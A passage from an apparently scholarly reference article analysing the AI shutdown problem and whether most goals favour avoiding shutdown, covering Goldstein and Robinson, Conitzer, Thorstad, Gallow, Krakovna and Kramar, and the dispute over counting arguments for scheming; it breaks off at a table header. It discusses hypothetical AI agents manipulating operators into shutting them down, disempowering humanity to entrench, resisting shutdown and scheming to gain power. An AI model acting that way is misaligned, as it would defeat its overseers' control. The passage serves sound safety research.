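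Goldstein and Robinson claim two further benefits of giving an AI the goal of shutting down. One is that shutdown is easier to define and reward in training than a goal such as human flourishing. The other is that it avoids what they call entrenchment, where an agent that has already reached its goal keeps using resources to make failure even less likely. Bostrom's paperclip maker does this when it checks its 32 paperclips again and again, but an AI that has shut down can't keep checking. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI could wrongly believe it had made a thousand paperclips, but perhaps could not wrongly believe that it no longer existed.

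They acknowledge that this argument leaves room for an AI to entrench itself before attempting shutdown. An AI that expects only one chance to shut down might disempower humanity first so that nobody interferes. They reply that people might stop it from disempowering them, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. People who noticed the danger could also let it shut down.

In the worked example's terms, they assume that the risk of being caught is higher than the risk of a restart. That is plausible for an AI that wants to be off once, but less reassuring for one that wants to be off for good, because the people who let it shut down could switch it on again later. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench than one seeking temporary shutdown, which might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. In the example,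 the AI seeking permanent shutdown has more reason to entrench whenever it could be restarted and would then lose its switch.

Their own plan makes restarts likely, because they regard an early shutdown as a safe failure, after which the designers can improve the AI's surroundings and try again with a new version. They also warn that an AI might regard all its copies and similar versions as itself, and try to destroy the world so that all of them stay off. Such an AI would see each new version as a restart.

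Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as the main objection to their proposal, and credit the objection to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. If people control the shutdown button, an AI whose goal is to be shut down has a reason to make them press it. This is the half of the theorem described earlier that concerns causing the button to be pressed, which Thornley proved in *The shutdown problem* (2024).

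The earlier calculation of how much preventing a press is worth to an agent also applies to causing one. If the agent can raise the probability of a press from g to h, it gains (h − g)(P − U) in expected utility, where P and U are again its expected utilities with the button pressed and unpressed. An agent that also values other things would weigh them against this gain, while an agent whose only goal is shutdown would consider only its chance of shutting down.

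Goldstein and Robinson reply that manipulation is a problem of designing the AI's surroundings, and that nobody has shown it to be unsolvable. Suppose an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off. The operators could respond with a "slow shutdown", which cuts its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, without switching it off completely. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the task. This reply works best when the misbehaviour is mild, because shutting the AI down doesn't undo harm it has already caused to provoke the shutdown.

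Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem drops Thornley's requirement that an agent not cause the shutdown button to be pressed, because causing this might be welcome in an agent whose actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) develops a similar proposal in which the AI's primary goal is shutdown and its secondary goal is useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, enclosures that restrict its access to the world. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the off switch lies just outside it. Visiting a particular public website might trigger the switch, so an AI that gained unrestricted web access could shut down immediately.

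Conitzer says that a shutdown-seeking agent may accumulate power while it is unable to shut down, possibly as a means of shutting down. Any ability that would let it gain dangerous power must therefore first give it a quick way to shut down. Even an agent that could shut down might delay while it arranged the world to suit its plan and backup plans, or might create other powerful AIs to make sure the shutdown had worked. He would add speed and minimal side effects to the goal, but notes that these are hard to specify precisely. Operators might also respond to a shutdown by restarting the AI with a stronger inner sandbox, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard.

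An agent that gives up all its power may leave active helpers behind. Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that can shut down only after producing enough paperclips, and so builds specialised AIs to help. If these helpers don't want to shut down, they could be dangerous after their maker is off. Goldstein and Robinson expect the maker to worry about unsafe helpers for the same reasons that people do, and so perhaps to give them shutdown goals too. But an agent that cares only about being off has no reason to care what its helpers do afterwards, unless they might switch it back on.

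A slight error in the goal can turn shutdown-seeking into shutdown avoidance. If training rewards an AI for pressing the button, it may come to value the pressing itself. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it would then have a reason to disable the button so that it could press it without shutting down. Conitzer considers making shutdown the goal, but the AI might then achieve it in a disastrous way, such as blowing up the world. He suggests combining the two, so that the AI's goal is to shut itself down by pressing the button.

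## How the answer depends on the measure over goals

Designers may be able to build an agent that wants to shut down, but whether such goals are rare among possible goals depends on how we weigh the possibilities. For the fruit example alone, the calculations so far have put the share of goals that rank shutdown first at one third, one quarter and one half, each time under a different rule. (The calculations in this section are again this reference's own unless otherwise credited.)

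### Why "most goals" needs a measure

In a finite collection, "most" means more than half. There are infinitely many utility functions, and in an infinite collection, counting doesn't determine what proportion of the members have a given property. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, one in ten is a multiple of ten. If we instead alternate between multiples of ten and other numbers, every number still appears exactly once, but one in two is a multiple of ten. The proportion depends on the order, and utility functions have no usual order.

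A claim about most goals needs a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of goals. No probability distribution can weight all goals equally if a utility can be any real number, because every interval of length 1 would need the same probability. The real line splits into infinitely many such intervals, and their probabilities must add up to 1, but they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were above zero.

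Restricting utilities to a range, such as 0 to 1, avoids this problem, but we still have to decide which quantity to spread probability evenly over. The principle of indifference tells us to treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any of them. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that this principle can give several answers to the same question. He considered a random chord of a circle, meaning a straight line between two points on it, and asked how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle.

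- If we fix one end of the chord and choose the other end evenly around the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose the chord's distance from the centre evenly between zero and the radius, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle, it is 1/4.

All three methods treat some set of possibilities evenly, and the question doesn't say which set to use.

We run into the same difficulty with goals. A patient agent's choice in the fruit example depends only on the differences between its utilities, and doubling all the differences doesn't change the choice. So we can describe a goal by two differences, plot them as a point on a plane, and keep only the point's direction from the centre. If the axes are "cherry minus shutdown" and "apple minus shutdown", shutdown is best for the goals where both differences are negative, and these cover 90 of the 360 degrees.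 If we change the second axis to "apple minus cherry", the same goals cover 135 degrees.

Treating all directions as equally likely therefore makes shutdown best for 1/4 of goals on the first pair of axes and 3/8 on the second. Drawing three independent utilities gives 1/3. If the axes are the sum and difference of the first pair of numbers, stretching one axis can bring the share as close as we like to 0 or 1/2. The share never exceeds 1/2 under any of these measures. Reversing a goal reverses its direction, so the measures are sign-symmetric, and shutdown can't be best for both a goal and its reverse.

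One way to choose between them is to ask which changes shouldn't affect the answer. If we know nothing that distinguishes the three outcomes, swapping their names shouldn't matter, so each has a 1/3 probability of coming first. But an agent being off may seem different from it eating a cherry in ways that matter, and then this argument doesn't apply.

### What the orbit count assumes

The orbit results avoid part of the problem. The orbit of a single goal is finite, so we can count its members. If, in every orbit, at least as many goals favor staying on as favor shutting down, we don't need to say how much weight one orbit gets compared with another. We still need to weight the goals within each orbit.

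Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They write that their voting analogy and the word "most" imply that they have "endowed each orbit with the counting measure", which gives every variant the same weight. They add that we might expect people to specify some variants more often than others.

Suppose that in some orbit, n variants favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown, and no variant is more than r times as likely as any other. The variants that favour shutdown then have at most r/(r + n) of the orbit's probability, which they reach when each is r times as likely as each variant that favours staying on. Most of the probability therefore still favours staying on as long as r is less than n.

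With two fruits, n is 2. If the two goals that rank shutdown first each have probability 0.3 and the other four each have 0.1, the agent accepts shutdown with probability 0.6, even though four of the six goals favour staying on. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown, some goals would have to be more than a thousand times as likely as others for the agent to be more likely to accept shutdown than to stay on. That factor may be small for goals, since people can describe some goals in a few words and others only with a long list.

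The theorems about distributions don't remove the need for a measure, because instead of deciding how to weigh goals, we have to decide how to weigh distributions over goals. Imagine a forecaster who thinks an agent has a 90% chance of valuing only shutdown, a 5% chance of valuing only the cherry and a 5% chance of valuing only the apple. Permuting the outcomes gives three distributions, and in two of them the agent has only a 5% chance of valuing shutdown. Most of the distributions therefore favour staying on, but the forecaster should still expect the agent to shut down.

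### Four measures compared

The table compares the counting measure with three alternatives, for a patient agent that can settle in shutdown or in any of n other outcomes. A simplicity prior gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, and c is the number of bits that adding a minus sign adds to a description's length.

| Measure | Unchanged by permutation? | Unchanged by sign reversal? | Share of goals for which shutdown is strictly best |
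|---|---|---|---|
| Counting measure on one orbit | yes | not always, as the reversed goals may lie in another orbit | 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties |
| Independent, identically distributed rewards | yes | only if the distribution is symmetric about its average | 1/(n + 1) if ties have probability zero |
| Sign-symmetric, otherwise arbitrary | not always | yes | at most 1/2 |
| Simplicity prior | no, and the weights can differ enormously | only up to a factor of 2^c | at most 2^c/(2^c + 1) |

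Permutation symmetry and sign symmetry are independent conditions. If we draw every reward from a distribution with a long tail of high values, swapping outcomes doesn't change the measure, but negating the rewards moves the tail to the low values. The measure that gave 1/4 above, based on directions in a plane, is sign-symmetric, but swapping shutdown with the cherry changes it.

For independent rewards, Turner and colleagues single out the uniform distribution from 0 to 1 as the one with maximum entropy, meaning roughly that it assumes the least about them. This depends on the scale, since rewards whose squares are uniform are not uniform themselves. The choice of distribution doesn't affect the share when each option's outcome is certain, as the earlier calculation with squared draws illustrated.

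The measure over goals matters when options involve chance. In the earlier example where the agent gets its chosen fruit nine times in ten, staying on is best with probability 0.63 under uniform rewards. Under exponential rewards, the probability is 0.65 if the long tail is at the high end and 0.61 if it is at the low end.

### Weighing goals by simplicity

To define a simplicity prior, we choose a programming language and let K(u) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program in that language that computes the utility function u. The prior gives u a weight proportional to 2^(−K(u)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

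Reversing a goal changes its complexity by at most a constant. Adding an instruction to negate the output of the shortest program for u gives a program for −u. The instruction is c bits long whatever u is, so K(−u) is at most K(u) + c. Negating −u gives back u, so K(u) is also at most K(−u) + c. The weights of the two goals therefore differ by at most a factor of 2^c.

This gives a weaker version of the one-half bound:

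1. Let a be the share of goals for which shutdown is strictly best.
2. The reversals of these goals have a share of at least a/2^c, and shutdown is strictly worst under all of them.
3. If the agent has any alternative to shutdown, no goal belongs to both groups. So a + a/2^c ≤ 1, which means that a ≤ 2^c/(2^c + 1).

If negating a goal adds nothing to the length of its description, the upper limit on the share is 1/2. The limit rises to 2/3 for c = 1, to 8/9 for c = 3 and to more than 99.9% for c = 10. The argument is therefore very informative about shutdown if negation adds very little length in the language, and almost uninformative otherwise. The true share may be much lower than these limits.

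Some permutations take many more bits to specify than others. Swapping shutdown with one of 1,000 other outcomes takes about 10 bits to specify which outcome, while an arbitrary rearrangement of 1,000 outcomes takes about 8,500 bits. Two goals in the same orbit can therefore have very different weights, so we can't treat their shares of the orbit as probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and each possible goal values exactly one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. If every goal has equal weight, the shutdown goal has a thousandth of the total. Now suppose we weight goals by simplicity, so that a goal's weight halves with each extra bit needed to specify its outcome. If shutdown takes 5 bits and every other outcome takes 15, the shutdown goal has weight 0.0313 and the other 999 goals together have weight 0.0305, so the shutdown goal has just over half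 of the total.

If we also include the reverse of each goal, which takes one extra bit to specify, shutdown is strictly best for 34% of the total weight, well below the limit of 2/3, and staying on is strictly best for 50%. The other 16% is on goals that penalise some other outcome and make both first moves equally good.

Turner has made a similar argument using swaps instead of sign reversals, and concluded that a simplicity prior must give a non-negligible share of its weight to goals that favour seeking power. Suppose a swap turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and describing the swap takes d bits. The goals that favour staying on then have at least 1/2^d times the weight of those that favour shutdown. This bound doesn't guarantee that goals favouring staying on have most of the weight.

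When goals with shorter programs get more weight, adding alternatives to shutdown may not strengthen the guarantee as it does in the orbit count. With n alternatives, there are n swaps, which produce n groups of goals that don't overlap. But specifying one of n equally long names takes about log₂ n bits, so each group may have only 1/n of the weight it would have if naming the outcome took no bits. The n groups together are then guaranteed only as much weight as one group would have without those extra bits. This removes the guaranteed odds of n to 1, but the real odds may still be high, because many goals that favour staying on have shorter programs that don't involve a swap.

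The value of c depends on the programming language. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) studied the same dependence in a measure of intelligence. Their measure adds up the total reward an agent earns in all suitable computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. The original version, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. Alexander and Hutter also allowed negative rewards (punishments), so every environment has a counterpart with the sign of every reward reversed.

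The universal machine, which acts as the programming language, determines whether an environment and its counterpart get equal weight. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify any universal machine so that the weights are equal, given a suitable way of encoding environments. In the modified machine, every program must begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, and changing the keyword reverses the sign of the rewards without changing the program's length. If we described goals in such a language, c would be 0 and the one-half bound would hold exactly.

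On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, because it loses in the counterpart environment whatever it earns by luck in the original. Without this symmetry, a very simple environment that gives every agent a total reward of 1 could make every agent's score positive. Alexander and Hutter regard the usual convention, in which positive numbers are rewards, as a bias that the keywords remove.

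They leave it as an exercise to show that a similar change makes a machine indifferent to permutations of actions or observations. We could do the same for outcomes by starting every program with a fixed-length code for a permutation. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, shutdown's short name would then give it no advantage, and its share would fall from just over half to one in a thousand. Under a preference for simple goals, how common shutdown goals are therefore depends on the language we choose.

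### How finely to divide the outcomes

Permutation symmetry treats each outcome as one unit, however little it differs from the others, so the count depends on how we distinguish outcomes. Thorstad bases an objection on this, replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step, but it can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available outside it, and the theorem that favoured staying on now favours entering Dreamland.

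Suppose the agent can settle in any of m states in Dreamland or k outcomes outside it. If we permute the utilities across all m + k options, the highest utility falls in Dreamland in m/(m + k) of the permutations. The table uses k = 4, and its last two columns change the assumptions as explained below.

| States in Dreamland (m) | All outcomes permuted separately | Agents outside can run the same processes | All states in Dreamland valued alike |
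|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 16 | 80% | 44% | 20% |

POWER changes in the same way. With independent uniform rewards, an agent that has just entered a Dreamland of 16 states has POWER of 16/17, while an agent outside Dreamland that can settle in any of four outcomes has POWER of 4/5. The agent in Dreamland is therefore more powerful by this measure, even though it can only count sheep in different ways.

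Thorstad poses a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers can tell their agents about Dreamland and let them lock themselves in. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent treats a large network of states much as it treats a single shutdown state, we can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

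One possible reply to the claim that most agents would enter is that an agent outside might be able to run the same processes as Dreamland, either on the hardware Dreamland runs on or on other machines. If we count these as m further outcomes outside, Dreamland's share becomes m/(2m + k), which is always below one half (third column of the table). The reply fails if the designers can reserve processes for Dreamland that an agent outside could never run.

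The stronger reply starts from the premise that the agent values all the states in Dreamland equally, and uses sign reversal instead of counting. If the states differed in value, a goal and its reverse could both favour Dreamland, one for counting sheep and the other for counting goats, so the share of goals favouring Dreamland could exceed one half. But when the states all have the same value, no choice the agent makes after entering affects the value it gets. If entering is strictly best under u, it is therefore strictly worst under −u, so the share is again at most one half for any m.

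This reply adds an assumption about what agents care about. Anyone who groups the states in Dreamland together because they are similar must also group similar outcomes outside. If the agent also valued all the outside outcomes equally, only two values would remain, and under a sign-symmetric measure without ties, each first move would be best for half of all goals. Staying on is therefore best for most goals only if the outside outcomes differ in ways that affect how agents value them. This is plausible if the alternatives to counting sheep include everything an agent could do in the world, but the structure of the environment alone doesn't establish it.

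Similarity is also a matter of degree, and two nearly identical states count as little more than one. Suppose Dreamland has two states, there is one outcome outside it, and all three utilities follow the same normal distribution. If the utilities are independent, Dreamland is best for 67% of goals. As the correlation between the utilities of the two Dreamland states rises to 0.5, 0.9 and 1, that share falls to 62%, 55% and 50%.

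### Desires sampled at random

Gallow chooses a measure explicitly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns a number to each "world", a complete way things might turn out, for how well it satisfies her desires. He says that her desires are "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for these numbers meet three main conditions:

- **Equal averages.** We expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree, μ.
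- **Symmetry.** For each world, a value at least x above μ is as likely as a value at least x below it.
- **Independence.** Learning how well some worlds satisfy her desires tells us nothing about the others.

Together, these conditions make the measure sign-symmetric for the purposes of choice. Reflecting all the values around μ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it is equivalent to reversing the signs and adding a constant, which doesn't affect choice. The measure needn't be permutation-symmetric, since the values of some worlds may be more spread out than those of others. Gallow also considers a measure with both symmetries, in which desires are "sampled normally", meaning that every world's value follows the same normal distribution.

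He mostly assumes what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which worlds are detailed enough to show which act Sia chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. This changes the probabilities in the earlier version of the fruit example, where an agent that stays on can still switch itself off later without penalty. There, switching off now and switching off later counted as the same outcome, and the agent stayed on with probability 3/4 with one fruit and 5/6 with two. If they are different outcomes with independent, identically distributed values, the probabilities fall to 2/3 and 3/4. Dividing the outcomes more finely makes shutdown more likely because the agent may now prefer switching off at once to switching off later.

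Gallow proves that, in a one-off decision, randomly sampled desires are as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be best overall. He shows that each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. Sign symmetry also caps this probability at one half, so if shutdown is one of three acts in a one-off choice, it is best with probability between 25% and 50%.

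Gallow finds three biases, meaning that Sia is more likely to make certain choices than if she picked uniformly at random from the available acts.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance, which Gallow proves for normally sampled desires. An act that could lead to many worlds has an expected utility that averages many independent values, so it tends to lie close to the mean, μ. An act with one certain result has a more variable value, so it is more likely to be the best act and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose one act leads to a single world, another leads to either of two with equal probability, and a third leads to any of four. Their chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%, which match the figures in Gallow's own illustration. He notes that if Sia is a highly novel and disruptive agent, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it.

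The second bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, a different prize is available each day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. If she commits to a complete plan at the start, only one plan has her take the first day's prize, and all the others have her wait. If she decides day by day, anticipating her later choices, she compares the first prize with the best of the rest. Either way, she is likely to wait, for the same reason that most goals lead the agent in the fruit example to stay on.

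But a bias towards having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if she commits to a plan at the start and her desires are sampled normally, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal. An agent that decides round by round is more likely to take the safe option than one that commits to a plan, but it has the same bias towards playing.

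The third bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. The three possible results are keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If the values of these results are independent and identically distributed, changing her desires is best only one time in three. This case has the same structure as the fruit example, with changing desires in place of shutdown.

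The biases can conflict, since an act that allows more choices may also leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would prevail in a decision a reader had proposed.

The independence condition is the easiest to dispute. It implies that we learn nothing about how much Sia values one world from how much she values another that differs by one grain of sand. Under most goals that people can describe, the values of such similar worlds are related, and the Dreamland calculation shows that correlated values can change the odds. In the same discussion, Gallow agreed that objections should focus on his probability distribution over desires, but he asked objectors to say which distribution he should use instead.

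## From a share of possible goals to the behaviour of real systems

Once we have chosen a measure, "most goals favour staying on" becomes a definite share. But an agent that somebody actually builds has one goal, or something close to one, and what the share tells us about that agent depends on how it came to have its goal. (The calculations in this section are again this reference's own unless otherwise credited.)

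### How far an agent would go

Thorstad distinguishes what would help with many goals from what many agents would pursue, and then considers how far they would pursue it. The argument that AI systems will seize power from humanity depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue certain means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid for their work, but almost nobody tries to control the whole world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

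Counting the goals for which an agent would prefer to stay on does not measure how strong that preference is. An agent that would give up 5 units of utility to stay on counts the same as one that would give up 0.1.

Thorstad quotes a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that does concern the degree of power-seeking: very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around them. He objects that their theorems are about avoiding shutdown, and that an agent might avoid shutdown in order to save the whales. Following Gallow, he adds that disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it could leave fewer others to interact with. Avoiding shutdown and seeking power were equivalent in a choice between two moves, but the difference matters again here because an agent can resist being switched off and have no use for control over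 anyone else.

### A rearranged goal does not move the agent

Thorstad's main objection to counting permuted goals uses an environment from Turner and colleagues in which the agent's first move is to shut down or enter one of two rooms. Each room has an entrance and two other states. Suppose the agent's rewards are 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of the two other states in the left-hand room, 1 for each of those in the right-hand room, and 0 for the entrances and the starting state. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it enters the right-hand room instead, and if we swap the 3 with one of the 2s, it enters the left-hand room.

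There are 1,680 different ways to arrange these eight rewards. A patient agent strictly prefers one of the rooms under 1,210 of them and shutdown under 321, and the other 149 are ties. (As before, the agent can stay in only one state of the left-hand pair.) The arrangements in this orbit therefore favour avoiding shutdown by nearly four to one. But the agent maximizes the rewards it has, so the other 1,679 arrangements, which Thorstad calls motivationally inert, have no effect on what it does.

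Thorstad thinks the most natural defence is that the count describes nearby possible agents. On this defence, an agent trained slightly differently could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements, so designers who train many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different parents and a different upbringing, he might have had these values the other way round, but it isn't plausible that he could *easily* have had them. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 possible arrangements, 18 of which rank a crime first, but this does not make him any more likely to commit one.

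The defender's best reply is that the count describes our uncertainty, not a force acting on the agent. Someone who doesn't know which goal training will produce still needs probabilities, and equal weights within each orbit are one way to supply them. The disagreement is then about whether equal weights are reasonable, which we can quantify. Suppose a decent upbringing makes a person 99.9% likely to rank helping first among the four outcomes. The 6 arrangements that do so share 99.9% of the probability and the other 18 share 0.1%, so each of the 6 is on average about 3,000 times as likely as each of the 18. A much smaller skew from training would be enough to make most agents in Thorstad's environment accept shutdown. Whether training produces such a skew depends on how learning works, which the model leaves out. Turner and colleagues leave the translation from optimal policies to learned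 ones to future work.

Thorstad expects capable systems to learn reasonable values even from imperfect training. He cites, among other evidence, a conversation in which he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave sensible reasons, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system does when it has a task to finish.

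### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only training-compatible goals. These are the reward functions under which the trained agent's action in each state it met during training is the best available.

Several different goals can pass this test. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same actions. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

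Krakovna and Kramar then describe a situation that the agent has never met:

- The agent is in a new state, from which it can't get back to any state it met in training.
- One action leads with certainty to a terminal shutdown state, which is also new.
- The other actions lead to further new states, including some that the agent can revisit for ever (recurrent states).

No reward is negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, not at every step as in Turner and colleagues' model.

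The proof adapts the swapping argument. It starts with a compatible goal under which shutdown is best, and a recurrent state that the agent can visit more than once in expectation, after discounting. Shutdown's single reward must be larger than that state's reward, since otherwise the repeated visits would be worth more. If the two rewards are swapped, the recurrent state gives the larger reward more than once and shutdown gives the smaller one once, so the agent avoids shutdown. Both states are new, so the swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training, and the goal remains compatible. With n suitable recurrent states, n such swaps each produce a different goal.

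So for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n others favour avoiding it. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random. Ignoring ties, the agent then avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

The farther away a state is, the more patient the agent must be. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and stay there, its discounted visits to that state add up to γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). The state passes the test for any γ above 0 if it is one step away, above 0.5 if it is two steps away, and above about 0.82 if it is ten steps away.

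They list their assumptions and hope that later work will relax them. Besides the random pick, the high discount factor, the non-negative rewards and the break with the training states, they assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent learns a goal at all.

The proof also seems to need an unlisted condition. If an action that the agent passed over in training leads to a new state, a swap could put a large reward there, and the trained action would no longer be the best. This can't happen if no action available in the training states leads out of them. Shutdown must also be a new state. If the designers often shut the agent down during training, the reward for shutdown is one that the swaps must leave unchanged, and the theorem no longer applies.

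### Reversing the rewards that training left open

Negating every reward usually makes a training-compatible goal incompatible with training. If the trained action was the best one in some training state, it becomes the worst, so the reversed goal is incompatible unless all the actions in that state were equally good. For example, an agent that learned to fetch coins is more likely to have a goal of fetching them than a goal of avoiding them. Training therefore breaks the sign symmetry that the cancellation argument depends on, at least in the states that training covers.

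But we can negate the rewards of the new states and leave the others unchanged. As long as no action leads from the training states to the new ones, this partial reversal leaves the training behaviour optimal, so the compatibility test alone can't exclude the resulting goal. It also negates the total value of every option the agent has in the new situation, because those options involve only new states. So the one-half bound still holds under any measure that gives compatible goals and their partial reversals equal weight, and shutdown is strictly best for at most half of the compatible goals.

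Krakovna and Kramar rule out these partial reversals by assuming that no reward is negative. The assumption matters a great deal, because shutdown pays only once. For a sufficiently patient agent, one recurrent state with a positive reward is eventually worth more than any shutdown reward, while if all the recurrent states have negative rewards, shutdown is better however unpleasant it is. The share of goals that favour shutdown therefore depends on how signs are distributed over the new states:

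| Rewards of the n recurrent states | Share of goals for which a very patient agent shuts down |
|---|---|
| All positive | 0 |
| All positive or all negative, with equal probability | 1/2 |
| Independently positive or negative, with equal probability | 1/2^n |

The second row is the same even split that AIXI produced.

We can also reverse the new rewards without making any of them negative. If they lie between 0 and some maximum M, we can replace each reward r with M − r. This reverses their order and keeps the training behaviour optimal. As long as one recurrent state has a reward strictly between 0 and M, a very patient agent avoids shutdown both before and after the reversal. So when the set is closed under reversal, almost all of its reward functions can favour staying on, or they can split evenly. The compatibility test doesn't settle which, because training doesn't determine where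 zero lies for states the agent has never seen.

### The dispute over counting arguments

Krakovna and Kramar's random pick is an example of a more general style of reasoning, which the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject an argument of this kind about scheming, where an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to escape and gain power. According to the argument, schemers can have a wide variety of ultimate goals, whereas a non-schemer's motives must be benign, so there are "more" possible schemers. One reason to doubt it is that similar counts fail elsewhere in machine learning. Of the functions that fit a network's training examples, far more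 fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks often do well on new examples. Training evidently doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report Belrose and Pope criticise, replied that if there is positive evidence that training is biased against schemers, it would be worth arguing for that bias directly. A count might be enough to worry somebody who knows nothing about the biases of training, but evidence about those biases could change that.

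Both sides can therefore accept the count as a starting point and disagree about how quickly it stops being a good guide. CoinRun partly supports each side. The agent learned a goal that differed from the intended one in a new situation, as Krakovna and Kramar's argument would lead us to expect. But that goal was closely tied to its training. A uniform draw over rewards for unseen states would almost never produce a goal as simple as "reach the end of the level", because swapping rewards among unseen states treats them as unrelated to anything the agent has met before.

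The goal an agent learns can also differ from the rewards its designers write down. Krakovna and Kramar cite a 2022 essay by Turner himself, "Reward is not the optimization target", for the point that a trained agent may not learn to optimize its training reward. They let the learned goal differ from the training reward, but still represent that goal as a reward function that the agent maximizes.

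### What we can predict from ignorance

Tarsney asks how much we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its final goal except that it has one. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. His result described earlier covers positions that offer everything another position does and more. His paper also defines a stronger sense of having more power, in which the agent can take any lottery available in the weaker position and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. With some idealisation, extra money, energy or computing power might give an agent this kind of advantage.

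Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the stronger position in such cases, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. The same is true if its goal is reversed, because the reversed agent can also shift probability towards what it wants. The result therefore doesn't need a measure over goals.

The condition is hard to meet, though. Staying on fails it even when the agent in the fruit example can switch itself off later without penalty, because shutdown is a certain outcome and no agent can make a certain outcome more likely. Tarsney thinks real choices will rarely if ever satisfy either condition exactly, because most actions close off something.

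He concludes that we can't always rank options by power without knowing an agent's goals by comparing two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows both positions with three outcomes.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Best result from ruling one out | Best result from favouring one | Preferred position |
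|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 8 | ruling one out |
| 10, 5, 0 | 7.5 | 7 | ruling one out |
| 10, 0, 0 | 5 | 6 | favouring one |

An agent that finds most outcomes good wants protection against the worst one, while an agent that finds most outcomes bad wants a better chance at the best one. The goals in the top and bottom rows are reversals of each other, up to a permutation and an added constant. Reversing goals therefore doesn't change the general usefulness of power, but it can change which kind of power an agent wants. If a measure included only these two goals and their permutations, and gave each goal the same weight as its reversal, agents would choose each position half the time.

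Tarsney expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with near certainty. Such a position is nearly as good as possible for every goal, so the problem of comparing different kinds of power mostly disappears. Agents are much harder to predict in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things they want.

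Tarsney briefly considers agents that dislike or enjoy seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an intrinsic aversion to power is as likely as an intrinsic attraction, so the tendency towards power might survive on balance. This assumes symmetry about one particular preference, and developers who train their systems to be cautious have a reason to reject it. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or close to random, but he remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

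### Tests of shortcuts by language models

Researchers can test what trained systems do without settling any of this. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten language models on both resource acquisition and interference with shutdown. They set seven tasks on a simulated work computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The table groups the shortcuts by type, using categories made for this reference, and asterisks mark the three tasks that produced most of the cases.

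| Type of shortcut | What was at stake in the task |
|---|---|
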